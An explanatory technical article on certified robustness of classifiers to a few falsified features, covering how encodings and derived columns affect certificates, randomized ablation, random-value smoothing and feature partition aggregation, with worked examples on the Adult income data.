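Research on images has the same ambiguity. A colour pixel consists of three numbers, one for each of its red, green and blue channels. Levine and Feizi count a pixel once however many of its channels differ, so an ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 features. Lee and colleagues count each channel separately, so the same photograph has 150,528.

Levine and Feizi compare their median certificate of 16 pixels on ImageNet with a median of 1 for Lee and colleagues, but the second figure counts channels. A pixel has three channels, so covering any change to one pixel takes a certificate for three channels. Lee and colleagues reach that on 33.8% of the images, compared with 53.8% for one channel. A certificate for 16 pixels covers up to 48 changed channels if they all lie in the same 16 pixels, but only 16 if each can be in a different pixel.

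### Numbers in place of categories

Integer encoding replaces each category with a number. If the occupations in the Adult dataset are numbered alphabetically, clerical work is 1, the armed forces 2, craft and repair 3, and management 4. A norm ball of radius 2 around a clerical worker then covers a change to the armed forces or to craft and repair, but not to management. If the analyst shuffles the codes, the same radius can cover different occupations, so the distances don't show which occupations are easy to falsely claim. A change of occupation counts as one changed feature however the categories are numbered.

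Target encoding replaces each category with its average outcome in the training data. Suppose 13% of clerical workers, 14% of machine operators and 48% of managers earn more than $50,000. The codes are then 0.13, 0.14 and 0.48, and a radius of 0.05 covers a change from clerical worker to machine operator but not to manager. The guarantee therefore covers changes between occupations with similar outcomes, which an applicant has the least reason to make.

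Target encoding merges categories that have the same average label, much as age bands merge ages. For evasion attacks, a certificate for r encoded features still covers r changed attributes. In a poisoning attack, false labels in the training data can also shift the codes, so one false label may affect many rows.

### Columns computed from other columns

Analysts often add columns computed from existing ones. Suppose a lender asks for monthly income, debt payments and living costs, then adds two columns: the ratio of debt payments to income, and the surplus left after debt payments and living costs. The decision is a majority vote, with one vote from each of the five columns.

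| Column | Votes to approve if | True application | Application with a false income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | at least $3,500 | $3,000: reject | $4,000: approve |
| Debt payments | at most $1,000 | $1,200: reject | $1,200: reject |
| Living costs | at most $1,400 | $1,500: reject | $1,500: reject |
| Debt-to-income ratio | at most 0.35 | 0.40: reject | 0.30: approve |
| Surplus | at least $1,000 | $300: reject | $1,300: approve |

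All five columns vote to reject the true application, so an attacker has to change at least three of them to win approval, and the count radius is 2 columns. But a single false answer about income changes three columns, and the application is approved by three votes to two. The certificate is correct, because it covers only rows with at most two changed columns, but anyone who reads it as protection against two false answers is mistaken.

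Grouping the columns by source repairs this. For each answer on the form, the analyst lists every column that depends on it:

| Answer on the form | Columns it can change | Number of columns |
|---|---|---|
| Income | income, ratio, surplus | 3 |
| Debt payments | debt payments, ratio, surplus | 3 |
| Living costs | living costs, surplus | 2 |

A certificate for r columns covers a set of false answers if together they can change at most r columns. The radius of 2 covers any lie about living costs, but a lie about income or debt payments can change three columns, so covering any single false answer takes r = 3. Covering any two takes r = 4, because both answers affect at least the surplus column and together can change only four columns.

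A verifier can also work with the groups directly and let all columns in a group change together. Letting them take any combination of values is sound but stricter than necessary, because it includes combinations that no application can contain, such as an income of $1,000 with a surplus of $5,000. Recomputing the ratio and the surplus for each possible answer excludes these combinations and can give a larger radius, but the calculation is harder.

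Derived columns also weaken norm-ball guarantees. Overstating income by $1,000 raises both the income and surplus columns by $1,000, so the L2 norm of the change is about $1,414. A radius of $1,000 therefore covers an overstatement of only about $707.

The Adult data record education twice. The man's bachelor's degree appears as a category and as the number 13, so a false degree changes two of the 14 features, or three of the 105 columns after one-hot encoding.

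Published results can be hard to interpret for the same reason. In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd report a median certificate of 3 features for house prices in Ames, Iowa, using a table with 352 features. The original records have about 80 attributes per house. In their earlier paper, *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022), they one-hot encoded the same data and added columns such as total square feet, the sum of the first-floor and second-floor areas. The 352 features are therefore probably encoded and derived columns.

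The model behind the median of 3 assigns features at random to 21 submodels, each with one vote. Unless related columns are kept together, two given columns land in different submodels about 95% of the time. A false value for neighbourhood or first-floor area could then change two votes by altering two related columns. On this reading, a certificate for three features covers one such false value and one change to an independent column, rather than three such false values.

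The added columns did no harm in the earlier paper because each submodel trained on different rows, and a row's derived columns stay with the row. When a designer splits columns instead, the natural remedy is to give all columns from one source to the same submodel. That works for one-hot columns but not for the lender's surplus, which has three sources, so the whole form would have to go to one submodel. The designer can drop the surplus, or let several submodels use the same source and count every vote that a false answer could change. Finding the exact radius with such overlaps is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

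Lee and colleagues also tested a more extreme example, molecules described by 1,024 binary features that record which chemical substructures are present. Replacing one atom can create or destroy several substructures, so this single edit may change many features.

### Missing values

An applicant who can lie about an answer can often leave it blank instead. For a feature-count certificate, the simplest treatment is to add "missing" to each attribute's possible values. A blank then counts as one changed attribute, like any other false value.

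A verifier has to check missing values separately, because a model may treat them differently from any actual value. XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, learns for each split which branch a row with a missing value should take. Suppose one stump adds 0.5 if capital gain is at most $5,000, and another adds 0.5 if it is above $10,000. Every dollar amount gives a total of 0 or 0.5. But if missing values go to the lower branch of the first stump and the upper branch of the second, a missing value gives 1.0, which a verifier would miss even if it tried every possible dollar amount.

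The number of columns a blank changes also depends on the encoding. With one-hot columns, a blank may appear as all zeros, which changes one column, or as a 1 in an extra "missing" column, which changes two. For numerical features, analysts often fill the gap with a typical value and add a column that flags it, so a blank can change two columns. If they estimate a missing income from occupation and education, the filled-in income is derived from those features, so a false occupation changes it too.

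A norm doesn't by itself define the distance between a number and a missing value. If the analyst replaces missing capital gains with the median, which is zero, leaving the man's answer blank changes his value by $2,174. A radius of $1,000 doesn't cover that change, but a person whose capital gain is zero could leave the answer blank without changing the value at all.

### Giving each feature its own scale

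An analyst who prefers a norm to a feature count can set the exchange rates between columns in several ways.

Standardizing divides each column by its standard deviation, which treats a change of one standard deviation as equally large in every column. In the Adult data, this makes 14 years of age equivalent to $7,500 of capital gain, or about $540 per year of age. Scaling each column to run from 0 to 1 gives a rate of about $1,370 per year of age, because ages run from 17 to 90 and capital gains from $0 to $99,999. Neither rate reflects how hard it is to lie about age or income.

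In *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd scaled every feature to between 0 and 1 for a nearest-neighbour model, because otherwise the feature with the largest numbers tends to dominate the distances. This scaling assumes that an attacker who inserts rows stays within each feature's original range. For ensembles, they avoided standardizing because the mean and variance depend on all training rows, so a single poisoned row could influence every submodel.

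The analyst can instead choose a scale sᵢ for each feature and limit the weighted norm √(Σ(δᵢ/sᵢ)²) to ε. The certified region is then an ellipsoid that extends ε·sᵢ along feature i. Gaussian smoothing gives such a certificate if each feature gets its own noise level σᵢ. Dividing each column by its noise level turns the problem back into ordinary smoothing with σ = 1, so the certificate covers every change with

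√(Σ(δᵢ/σᵢ)²) < Φ⁻¹(p).

With noise levels of 5 years for age, $2,000 for capital gain and 4 hours for the working week, and a 90% vote, the region extends 6.4 years, $2,563 and 5.1 hours along the three axes. Raising the man's age by 3 years and lowering his hours by 4 gives a weighted norm of 1.17, which is below the limit of 1.28. Adding $1,000 of capital gain as well raises the norm to 1.27, just under the limit, but if the addition is $1,500, the norm is 1.39 and the certificate no longer applies.

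Summarizing the ellipsoid by a single radius loses most of this information. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) reports an ordinary L2 radius for noise that differs between dimensions, and that radius depends only on the smallest variance. In the example, the radius is 5.1, which means 5.1 hours, 5.1 years or $5.10, depending on which feature changes.

In *ANCER*, Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) compare whole regions instead. They call one certificate superior to another if its region contains the other's, and they measure size by volume. Changing dollars to cents multiplies the volume of both regions by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't depend on the units. But volume doesn't account for which changes the attacker wants to make. If a region becomes three times as long in age and half as long in capital gain, its volume grows by 50%,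 but a lender worried about falsely reported gains has less protection.

Eiras and colleagues choose the shape of the noise separately for each input, to maximize the volume of the certified region. An altered row may therefore receive noise of a different shape from the original row's, whereas the usual proof assumes the two shapes are the same. To handle this, they use a memory-based method, which records earlier predictions and their certified regions so that later ones cannot contradict them.

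A separate interval for each feature is easier to explain to someone outside the field. The certificate might cover every row in which age moves by at most 2 years, capital gain by at most $1,000 and weekly hours by at most 4, all simultaneously. The region is a box, and an interval can extend further in one direction than the other, for example if applicants only overstate their gains. The ellipsoid above contains this box, since even the corners have a weighted norm of only 1.19. If the limit on hours were 5 instead of 4, the corners would fall outside the ellipsoid.

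| Method | What it assumes | Who or what sets the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Standardizing | One standard deviation matters equally in every column | The training data |
| A weight or noise level per feature | Features share one budget at fixed exchange rates | The analyst, or an optimizer that seeks volume |
| An interval per feature | Every feature may reach its own limit at once | Someone who knows the measurement errors or the checks on each answer |

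Intervals and weights work best when someone can justify the numbers. A hospital may know that a blood-pressure reading is accurate to within 5 units. But a lender rarely knows that an applicant would overstate income by $1,000 but not by $2,000.

### What a tabular certificate must state

A reader can interpret a certificate for a table only if it specifies:

- whether it counts original attributes, encoded columns or groups with a common source, and how many of these the table has;
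- how the analyst encoded each category and which raw answers each derived column depends on;
- which values a changed feature may take, including values outside the training range and blanks;
- for a norm, the values of p and ε and the scale of every column in its original units;
- which data the analyst used to set the scales and codes, and whether the attacker could have altered them;
- which features the guarantee holds fixed.

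## How does hiding random features certify a classifier?

Randomized ablation produces feature-count certificates for almost any classifier. It classifies many copies of a row, each with most of the features hidden, and returns the most common answer. An attacker who changes a few features can influence only the copies that show at least one of them, which limits how many votes can change. Levine and Feizi introduced the method in 2019 as a counterpart to Gaussian smoothing, with hidden features in place of added noise.

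### The procedure

For the man in the Adult data, one round with m = 3 works like this:

1. Pick three of the 14 features at random, with every set of three equally likely.
2. Replace the other 11 values with a null symbol, which stands for "no information".
3. Run the base classifier on the result and record its answer.

One copy of the row might show only the man's age, bachelor's degree and country, and another only his occupation, race and weekly hours. The smoothed classifier returns the base classifier's most common answer across many such copies. An ordinary classifier would do badly on such incomplete rows, so Levine and Feizi trained the base classifier on inputs with features hidden in the same way, using the same m.

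The null symbol needs an encoding that differs from every real value. For black-and-white digits, Levine and Feizi wrote each pixel value s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and the null symbol as (0, 0), which no real pixel can produce. When they instead filled hidden pixels with the average grey, the median certificate fell only from 8 pixels to 7. Few pixels have exactly that shade, so the network could still distinguish hidden pixels from real ones.

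Replacing a hidden feature with a typical value is riskier in a table. The median capital gain is zero, as is most people's true value, so a hidden gain would look the same as a real zero. An extra "hidden" category avoids this, as does the branch for missing values in a library such as XGBoost. A poor encoding can lower accuracy and shrink the certificates, but they remain valid because the proof works for any encoding that doesn't depend on the hidden values.

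### The bound

Suppose an altered row x′ differs from x in r features, and we hide the same features in both rows. If none of the m visible features is among the changed ones, the two copies are identical and get the same answer. Writing C(n, k) for "n choose k", there are C(d, m) possible sets of visible features, and C(d − r, m) of them avoid all the changed features. The share of sets that include at least one changed feature is therefore

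Δ = 1 − C(d − r, m)/C(d, m).

Let p be the share of copies that give the majority answer on the original row. In the worst case, all the copies that show a changed feature gave the majority answer before the attack and give another answer after it. The share then falls from p to p − Δ, so the certificate holds for r changed features if

p − Δ > 0.5.

For a single changed feature, Δ is m/d, because each feature is visible in that share of the copies. The size of the change doesn't matter, so the method needs no common scale for the columns and no limits on their values.

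With more than two classes, the leading class can also be safe with less than half the vote. An attack can lower the leading class's share by at most Δ and raise another's by at most Δ, so a lead of more than 2Δ is enough to keep the prediction from changing.

An image has too many sets of pixels to try them all, so Levine and Feizi estimate p by sampling, with the procedure Cohen and colleagues used for Gaussian noise. They use 1,000 copies to find the leading answer and 10,000 new ones to compute a lower bound on its share. In most of their experiments, a certificate is wrong with probability at most α = 0.05. The classifier also predicts from samples, and it abstains when the leading answers are too close to separate.

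### How many features to keep

Levine and Feizi's first experiments used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Their results show the trade-off in m:

| Pixels kept, m | Accuracy | Median certified robustness, in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | minus infinity |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
| 70 | 98.2% | 6 |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 |

With five visible pixels, the network could rarely recognize the digit. Showing more pixels made it more accurate but also made each copy more likely to include a changed pixel. At m = 45, a certificate for eight changed pixels requires about 87.8% of the copies to receive the same label. At m = 100, a certificate for only five requires more than 99.5%, and a certificate for eight is impossible.

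Smoothing reduced accuracy only slightly on the digits, where an ordinary network was right on 99.1%, but more on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With 75 of 1,024 pixels visible, the smoothed classifier had a median certificate of 7 pixels and was right on 78.3% of the photographs, compared with 93.0% for an unprotected network. The base classifier had also memorized much of its training set. It was right on 99.3% of the ablated training images but only 74.1% of the ablated test images, which surprised Levine and Feizi because the network was almost never trained on the same ablation of an image twice.

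### A table with 14 columns

For the Adult data, which has 14 features, the bound gives these thresholds. Each entry is the vote share that p must exceed, and a dash means even a unanimous vote is not enough.

| Features kept, m | Possible sets | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.571 | 0.643 | 0.714 |
| 2 | 91 | 0.643 | 0.775 | 0.896 |
| 3 | 364 | 0.714 | 0.896 | – |
| 4 | 1,001 | 0.786 | – | – |
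| 5 | 2,002 | 0.857 | – | – |
| 6 | 3,003 | 0.929 | – | – |
| 7 | 3,432 | – | – | – |

Any certificate at all requires hiding more than half of the features. A certificate for two changed features allows at most three visible ones.

In the three-stump income model, suppose a stump adds nothing to the score when its feature is hidden. All three stumps give negative values for the man in the Adult data, and a score of zero also means "no", so with m = 3 all 364 copies vote "no". Since p = 1, the certificate covers any change to two features. The original model changed its answer when he reported a false capital gain, but here that lie flips only the 78 copies in which capital gain is visible. His true radius is also 2, because lying about capital gain, marital status and occupation together makes 199 copies vote "yes", which flips the prediction.

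This robustness comes with wrong answers on other rows. A married manager with no capital gain has a score of −0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.7, so the original model predicts an income above $50,000. But marital status or occupation is visible in only 144 of the 364 copies. The model predicts "no" for the other 220, which contain no sign of a high income, so the smoothed classifier also predicts "no". A base classifier trained on ablated rows would do better by also using education, age and working hours, but each of these columns would still be visible in only three out of every 14 copies.

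### Trying every subset

With so few columns, the analyst can run the base classifier on all 364 sets instead of sampling. This takes far fewer runs than the 11,000 that Levine and Feizi used per image. The vote share is then exact, so the certificate has no probability of error. Certifying one changed feature requires 261 votes, and certifying two requires 327.

A full list of votes also allows a better bound than the formula for Δ. The formula assumes that every copy with a changed feature voted for the majority answer before the attack, but some may already have voted against it, and the attacker gains nothing from them. Suppose 326 copies vote "no" and 38 vote "yes". For any two features, at least one is visible in 144 copies, so the formula leaves 182 "no" votes, a tie. If at least one feature from every pair is visible in one of the 38 dissenting copies, an attacker can take away at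 most 143 "no" votes. That leaves 183, a majority, so the certificate for two features holds. A computer can check this quickly because there are only 91 pairs and 364 votes.

The improved certificate is still incomplete because it assumes that an attacker can change the prediction on every affected copy at once, even though a value that changes the prediction on one copy may not change it on another.

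Enumeration becomes impractical as tables get wider. There are 142,506 ways to choose 5 columns from 30, which a fast model can handle, but more than 200 trillion ways to choose 10 from 128.

### Why narrow tables are harder than images

The bound depends mainly on the fraction of features that stay visible. A certificate for two changed features allows about 29% of all features to stay visible, which is 229 pixels of a handwritten digit, 37 columns of a table with 128, or 3 columns of the Adult data. The digit classifier was right 98.8% of the time with only 100 random pixels, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. In a table, a single column may be the only record of an important fact. If only the capital gain column shows that someone has a high income, then with three visible columns (m = 3) more than three quarters of the copies hide that evidence.

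Unbalanced classes make this worse. About 76% of the people in the Adult data earn $50,000 or less, so a base classifier with little information will tend to predict that class. The smoothed classifier could then give low earners large radii while misclassifying most high earners, much like a classifier that always predicts low income.

Overlapping information between columns makes it easier to classify a row from only some of its columns, but a certificate against false answers then requires hiding related columns together. If the two education columns of the Adult data form one group, 13 groups remain. With three groups visible, a certificate for two false answers requires a vote share above 0.923, compared with 0.896 when the education columns are hidden separately. One-hot columns that encode the same attribute should also be shown or hidden together.

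Wider tables give ablation more features to choose from. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* converts two regression tasks, with 128 and 352 features, to classification and uses ablation as a baseline on them.

### Random values in place of a null symbol

Lee and colleagues developed a different scheme at about the same time. It keeps each feature with a fixed probability, here called q, and otherwise replaces it with a different value chosen at random from the same column. The scheme doesn't mark which values it has replaced.

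The certificate again depends on how much the copies of x and x′ overlap. Suppose the attacker changes one feature that has K other possible values. The original value appears in a share q of the copies before the change and in a share (1 − q)/K after it, when it can arise only by chance. The vote share can fall by at most the difference, so one changed feature requires

p > 0.5 + q − (1 − q)/K.

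If every feature has 14 possible values and q is 3/14, the threshold for random replacement is 0.654, lower than the 0.714 for ablation with three of 14 features visible. But a high p is harder to reach with random replacement, because the base classifier has no indication of which values are true. A copy of the man's row might describe a 72-year-old farmer with a bachelor's degree and a capital gain of $41,310, when only the degree is true. Ablation replaces hidden values with a null symbol, so every visible value is true.

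Levine and Feizi calculated this loss of information for ImageNet-sized images, counting each colour channel of a pixel as a separate feature. When each scheme kept about 10% of the values, both needed the same vote share, 59.6%, to certify robustness to one changed feature. An ablated image then conveyed 116,168 bits of information about the original, compared with about 50,590 for an image with random replacements. The calculation assumes that all images are equally likely, so it is only a rough guide to real data. In practice, the median certificate on handwritten digits was 8 pixels with the null symbol and 4 with random values.

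For several changed features, Lee and colleagues sort all possible noisy copies by how many times more likely they are to come from x than from x′. The worst possible base classifier gives the majority answer on the copies with the highest ratios, until these make up a share p of the copies of x, and another answer on the rest. Its share of majority answers around x′ is the guaranteed minimum. Grouping copies with the same ratio keeps the calculation finite, but it can still be slow. For ImageNet it took about four days for each combination of q and r, though the result applies to any image and any model. For the digits it took less than a second. A table with 14 columns has at most 225 groups, so computing time is not a problem.

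To check how much the worst-case assumption lowers the certified share, Lee and colleagues also searched every possible change to one or two pixels of their black-and-white digits. For one pixel, 95.4% of the digits were correctly classified and robust, and the method certified 92.1%. For two pixels, the figures were 92.6% and 77.4%. Many of the digits it failed to certify at two pixels were therefore correctly classified and robust.

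### Exact certificates for restricted decision trees

Knowing how the base classifier works can close this gap. Lee and colleagues show how to do this for a two-class decision tree that has 0/1 features and uses each feature at most once. A simple recursion then gives the vote share. At each split, the copy takes the original row's branch with probability q and the other branch with probability 1 − q.

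Take a tree that answers "yes" if the first feature is 1, and otherwise answers "yes" only if the second feature is 1. For a row with both features equal to 1 and q = 0.8, the vote share for "yes" is

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96.

If an attacker changes either feature, the share falls to 0.84. Changing both lowers it to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, which flips the prediction. The exact radius is therefore 1, and computing it requires no sampling.

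For a larger tree, the method finds the worst change in each subtree and combines the results from the bottom up. This works because no feature appears in two places, so a change in the left subtree cannot affect the right one. This restriction limits the method's practical use, since boosted ensembles normally split on the same feature many times.

On the molecule data with 1,024 binary features, an attacker could always push an ordinary tree's predicted probability all the way to the wrong answer by changing one feature. The smoothed tree was consistently more robust. Its exact worst-case probability for the right answer was on average 0.358 higher than the general certificate guaranteed for one changed feature, and 0.402 higher for two, so a certificate that ignores a tree's structure can miss most of the robustness that could be guaranteed.

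### Sparse tables of zeros and ones

Random replacement fails in a different way when nearly all the values are zero. In the one-hot version of the Adult data, each person has a 1 in eight of the 99 categorical columns and a 0 in the other 91. If the noise flips each entry with probability 0.2, a noisy copy keeps an average of 6.4 of the 8 original 1s but gains 18.2 false 1s.

*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) addresses this with separate probabilities for deleting a 1 and adding a 1. The work mainly concerns graphs, such as a network of 2,810 scientific papers with about six links each. Flipping each possible link in that network with a probability of just 1% would add about 28 random links per node, far more than the six or so real ones.

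For the Adult data, suppose the noise deletes each 1 with probability 0.6 and adds each missing 1 with probability 0.01. A noisy copy then contains, on average, 3.2 genuine 1s and 0.9 false 1s. Changing a person's occupation from clerical to managerial deletes one 1 and adds another. Before the change, 39.6% of copies have a 1 for clerical work and a 0 for managerial work. Afterwards, only 0.6% do. The vote share can therefore fall by at most 39 percentage points, so the certificate requires p above 0.89. If the noise instead flipped every entry with probability 0.2, the same certificate would require p above 0.969, and the copies would contain many false categories.

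The certificate states separate limits for additions and deletions, which is useful when an attacker can do one more easily than the other. For example, a loan applicant may be able to claim extra qualifications but not remove a default from a credit file. To cover any r changes, the analyst checks every way of dividing r between additions and deletions.

The calculation is also fast. Bojchevski and colleagues sort the copies into groups, and the number of groups is one more than the number of changed entries, no matter how many columns the table has. Changing one category alters two entries, so it needs only three groups.

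A noisy row can contain two occupations or none, so the base classifier has to learn to handle rows that could not describe a real person. The two flip probabilities apply only to 0/1 columns, so a table that also has numeric columns needs another kind of noise for those.

### Tightening the bound for ablation

Bojchevski and colleagues described Levine and Feizi's certificate as fast but not tight. Jia and colleagues later showed that it was nearly tight. They refined the bound slightly and proved that no larger radius can be certified for the single most likely answer from the vote shares alone. For any larger number of changed features, there is a base classifier with the same vote shares for which that answer would lose or tie. A larger certificate therefore requires higher vote shares or further information, such as the list of dissenting copies in the 364-vote example.

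The refinement uses the fact that every vote share is a whole number of sets divided by C(d, m). If sampling gives a lower bound of 326.4 "no" votes from 364 sets, the true number must be at least 327. For images, the rounding is negligible because the number of sets is very large. It could matter for the Adult data, but enumerating the sets gives the exact number anyway.

Estimating vote shares more accurately from samples made a larger difference. Levine and Feizi bounded the runner-up's share by 1 − p, as if all the remaining votes went to one class. Jia and colleagues estimated the shares of all classes together, which raised certified accuracy on photographs by 1.4 to 4.2 percentage points. A task with two classes gains nothing from this, because the other class gets all the remaining votes.

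Ablation can also certify that the correct label stays among the k most likely ones. This could suit a hospital system that suggests three diagnoses, but it is useless for a yes-or-no decision.

Their experiments also compared ablation with certificates converted from L2 radii. The table gives the certified accuracy of the single most likely answer on 500 test images, with the best noise level for Gaussian smoothing and for random values at each number of pixels:

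| Method | CIFAR-10, 1 pixel | CIFAR-10, 5 pixels | ImageNet, 1 pixel | ImageNet, 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian smoothing, converted from L2 | 11.8% | 0% | 22.6% | 0% |
| Random values (Lee and colleagues) | 18.8% | 0% | 33.8% | 7.0% |
| Ablation, original estimate | 70.4% | 61.0% | 60.2% | 58.6% |
| Ablation, joint estimate | 74.6% | 63.6% | 63.4% | 60.8% |

Ablation certified that the correct label would stay among the top three predictions for 69.2% of ImageNet photographs under changes to five pixels, while the converted L2 certificate guaranteed this for 9.0%.

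Ablation leads partly because it hides a pixel's three colour channels at once, while the other two methods have to cover each channel separately. A numerical column in a table has only one value per row, so ablation's lead there would probably be smaller, and it would shrink further because most tables have few columns. But ablation also works for columns whose values have no limits, where an L2 certificate can't be converted into a guarantee on the number of changed features.

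### Recent work on smoothing

Some of the newest papers on randomized smoothing improve norm-ball certificates but not the ablation bound. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) introduces more efficient confidence intervals for the vote shares and a radius based on how quickly the classifier's output can change near an input. Such intervals might also help ablation on tables with many classes and too many columns to enumerate.

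*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification almost ten times faster by replacing much of the sampling with a formula. On CIFAR-10 it reports a certified accuracy of 76.1% at an L1 radius of 3, against 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. If the colour channels run from 0 to 1, that radius covers any change to one pixel, so the figure is close to the 74.6% that Jia and colleagues obtained with ablation. However, the two results come from different models, and the formula relies on a locally linear approximation of the network, whereas ablation assumes nothing about the base classifier.

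Some tabular security systems also still use norm balls. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds noise to a chosen group of traffic features and certifies an L2 radius. The paper also tests the system against attacks crafted on a boosted-tree model. In every test, the share of predictions that survived exceeded the certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points. Part of that gap arises because the survival rate excludes records the system misclassified before the attack. The attacks changed each feature by at most 0.15, so they did not test what happens when an intruder replaces one field of a record entirely.

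## Can a model be built so that a few features cannot change its answer?

Randomized ablation runs one classifier on many random subsets of the columns. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, by Hammoudeh and Lowd, instead proposes feature partition aggregation. This method divides the columns among several classifiers before training, and each classifier votes on the answer. Every column belongs to exactly one classifier, so an attacker who changes one feature can change at most one vote.

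### Half the vote gap

The designer splits the d features into T groups that don't overlap and trains one submodel on each group. The ensemble returns the label with the most votes. For the man in the Adult data, seven hypothetical submodels might vote like this:

| Columns the submodel uses | Income above $50,000? |
|---|---|
| age, weekly hours | no |
| education, years-of-education code | yes |
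| marital status, relationship | no |
| employer, occupation | no |
| capital gain, capital loss | no |
| race, native country | no |
| sex, census weight | no |

The vote is six to one for "no". If he falsely reports a capital gain of $99,999, the worst result is five to two. A second false answer can make it four to three, and a third can flip the prediction. His row is therefore certified against two changed features.

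Each changed vote takes one vote from the winner and can give one to a rival, so the gap between them shrinks by two. If n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, the certified radius is

r = (n₁ − n₂ − t)/2, rounded down,

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 if it would go to the winner. Ties matter only when the gap is even. Suppose eight submodels vote six to two for "no". Two changed votes produce a tie at four each, so the radius is 2 if ties go to "no" and 1 if they go to "yes". Hammoudeh and Lowd number the labels and give every tie to the lowest number.

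Computing the certificate takes T classifications and no sampling, so the certificate holds with certainty. Its radius is the largest that can be guaranteed from the votes alone, because an attacker might be able to make a submodel give any answer by changing one of its features. Real submodels often give the same answer after such a change, in which case the true radius may be larger.

With T submodels, no radius can exceed T/2, and if T is odd, every radius is below T/2. On the Adult data, the most extreme design gives each of the 14 columns its own submodel. A unanimous vote then certifies the prediction against changes to any seven features if the predicted label wins ties, and any six if it doesn't. These radii add up to 13, the maximum for two rows with different labels in a 14-column table.

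The drawback of a large T is that each submodel uses few columns. Only one of the seven submodels uses capital gain, so the other six can outvote it even when the gain is large. Splitting the columns can also separate features that interact. Suppose borrowers tend to default when the loan is large and their income is low, but neither fact alone predicts default. If loan size and income go to different submodels, no submodel can learn the pattern. Hammoudeh and Lowd advise designers to give every submodel enough information and to keep interacting features together, which becomes harder as T grows.

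### A run-off for more than two classes

With several classes, votes for a third label do not add to the gap between the top two, so Hammoudeh and Lowd also use a run-off. They take it from work on ensembles that divide the training rows instead of the columns.

Suppose nine submodels vote on diagnoses A, B and C, with four votes for A, three for B and two for C, and ties go to the earlier letter. Under the ordinary rule, the radius is 0 because moving one vote from A to B makes B the winner. In a run-off, all nine submodels vote again between A and B, each for the one it scores higher. If both submodels that voted for C score A higher than B, A wins six to three.

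An attacker can try to defeat A in three ways:

- Make B win the second round. This takes two changed submodels, which turn six to three into four to five.
- Get C into the second round in place of B and make C beat A. If the submodels that voted for B all prefer A to C, then A leads C by seven to two, and this takes three changed submodels.
- Push A out of the top two. Moving one of A's votes to B and another to C leaves A with two votes, B with four and C with three, so this takes two changed submodels.

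No single change is enough, so the radius rises from 0 to 1. The general formula uses whichever of these routes needs the fewest changes. The recursion for pushing a label out of the top two is worth checking before programming the formula, because the paper's supplement prints a minimum where the main text has a maximum. The minimum would give a radius of 0 in this example.

The run-off raised the median certificate from 9 to 12 pixels on handwritten digits and from 11 to 13 on CIFAR-10 photographs, while the improved version of ablation reached 10 on both. The run-off makes no difference when there are only two classes, because the second round repeats the first.

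### When an attacker controls a whole column

The same vote count also protects against poisoning. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a sensor network in which each sensor supplies one column. An attacker who takes over one sensor can falsify its column in every training row and every later row. Defences against poisoning usually cover only a limited number of altered rows, typically less than 1% of the training set, but this attacker has altered all of them. Ablation doesn't protect against this attack either, because its single base classifier learns from all the columns. A false column can therefore affect its predictions on every input, even one in which that column is hidden.

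When submodels use separate features, corrupting one feature affects only the submodel that uses it. Suppose seven sensors each feed a different submodel, and an attacker controls the third sensor. The third submodel is trained on false readings and may vote for anything. The other six receive the same training columns, labels and new readings as they would without the attack, so if training is deterministic, they are the same models and cast the same votes.

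A certificate for r features therefore covers any attack that changes at most r columns, whether in the training data, the new row or both. This includes backdoor attacks, which plant a pattern in the training data and trigger it later. A column corrupted in both places counts once, so an attacker who falsifies sensor 3 during training and sensors 3 and 5 at prediction time has used two features. On a weather dataset with about three million training rows, Hammoudeh and Lowd certified 35.1% of the test predictions against seven corrupted columns, or about 21 million false values.

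The guarantee assumes that the training labels are uncorrupted. All submodels learn from the same labels, so one corrupted label could change every vote. One remedy is to divide both the rows and the columns among the submodels. The radius then limits the total number of corrupted columns and labels, but each submodel has less data. Another version withholds less data by giving each submodel its columns in all rows, but the labels for only its share of the rows. Hammoudeh and Lowd prove the same formula for both versions and leave open which gives larger certificates.

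Data preparation can also break the guarantee. If an analyst fills in missing incomes from people's occupations, a corrupted occupation column can change two votes. Standardizing is safe here because a column's mean and standard deviation depend only on that column, though it is risky in an ensemble that divides the rows.

One organization often supplies several columns. If a bank buys five columns from a credit bureau and gives each to a different submodel, a breach at the bureau can change five votes. If all five columns go to the same submodel, the breach can change only one vote.

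### Results on weather and house prices

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the method on two regression datasets. In Weather, the model predicts the ground temperature from features such as date, time of day, longitude and latitude, and a prediction counts as correct if it is within 3 °C. In Ames, the model predicts the sale price of a house, and a prediction counts as correct if it is within 15%. Weather has 128 columns and 531,720 test rows, while Ames has 352 columns and 293 test rows.

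The ensemble turns a numerical prediction into a vote by returning the median of its submodels' predictions. Suppose the true temperature is 15 °C, a prediction counts as correct if it lies between 12 and 18, and seven submodels predict 11, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17 and 19. The median is 15, which is correct. Only one submodel is above 18, so the vote on whether the temperature is at most 18 is six to one, which certifies two changed features. The vote on whether it is at least 12 is also six to one. The radius is the smaller of the two results, here 2. This calculation uses the true temperature, so it measures performance on a test set. For a new row, an operator could apply the same method to an interval around the model's own prediction.

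The table shows the setting with the largest median for each method:

| Task | Method | Setting | Accuracy | Median certified robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Partition, boosted trees | T = 21 | 76.1% | 4 |
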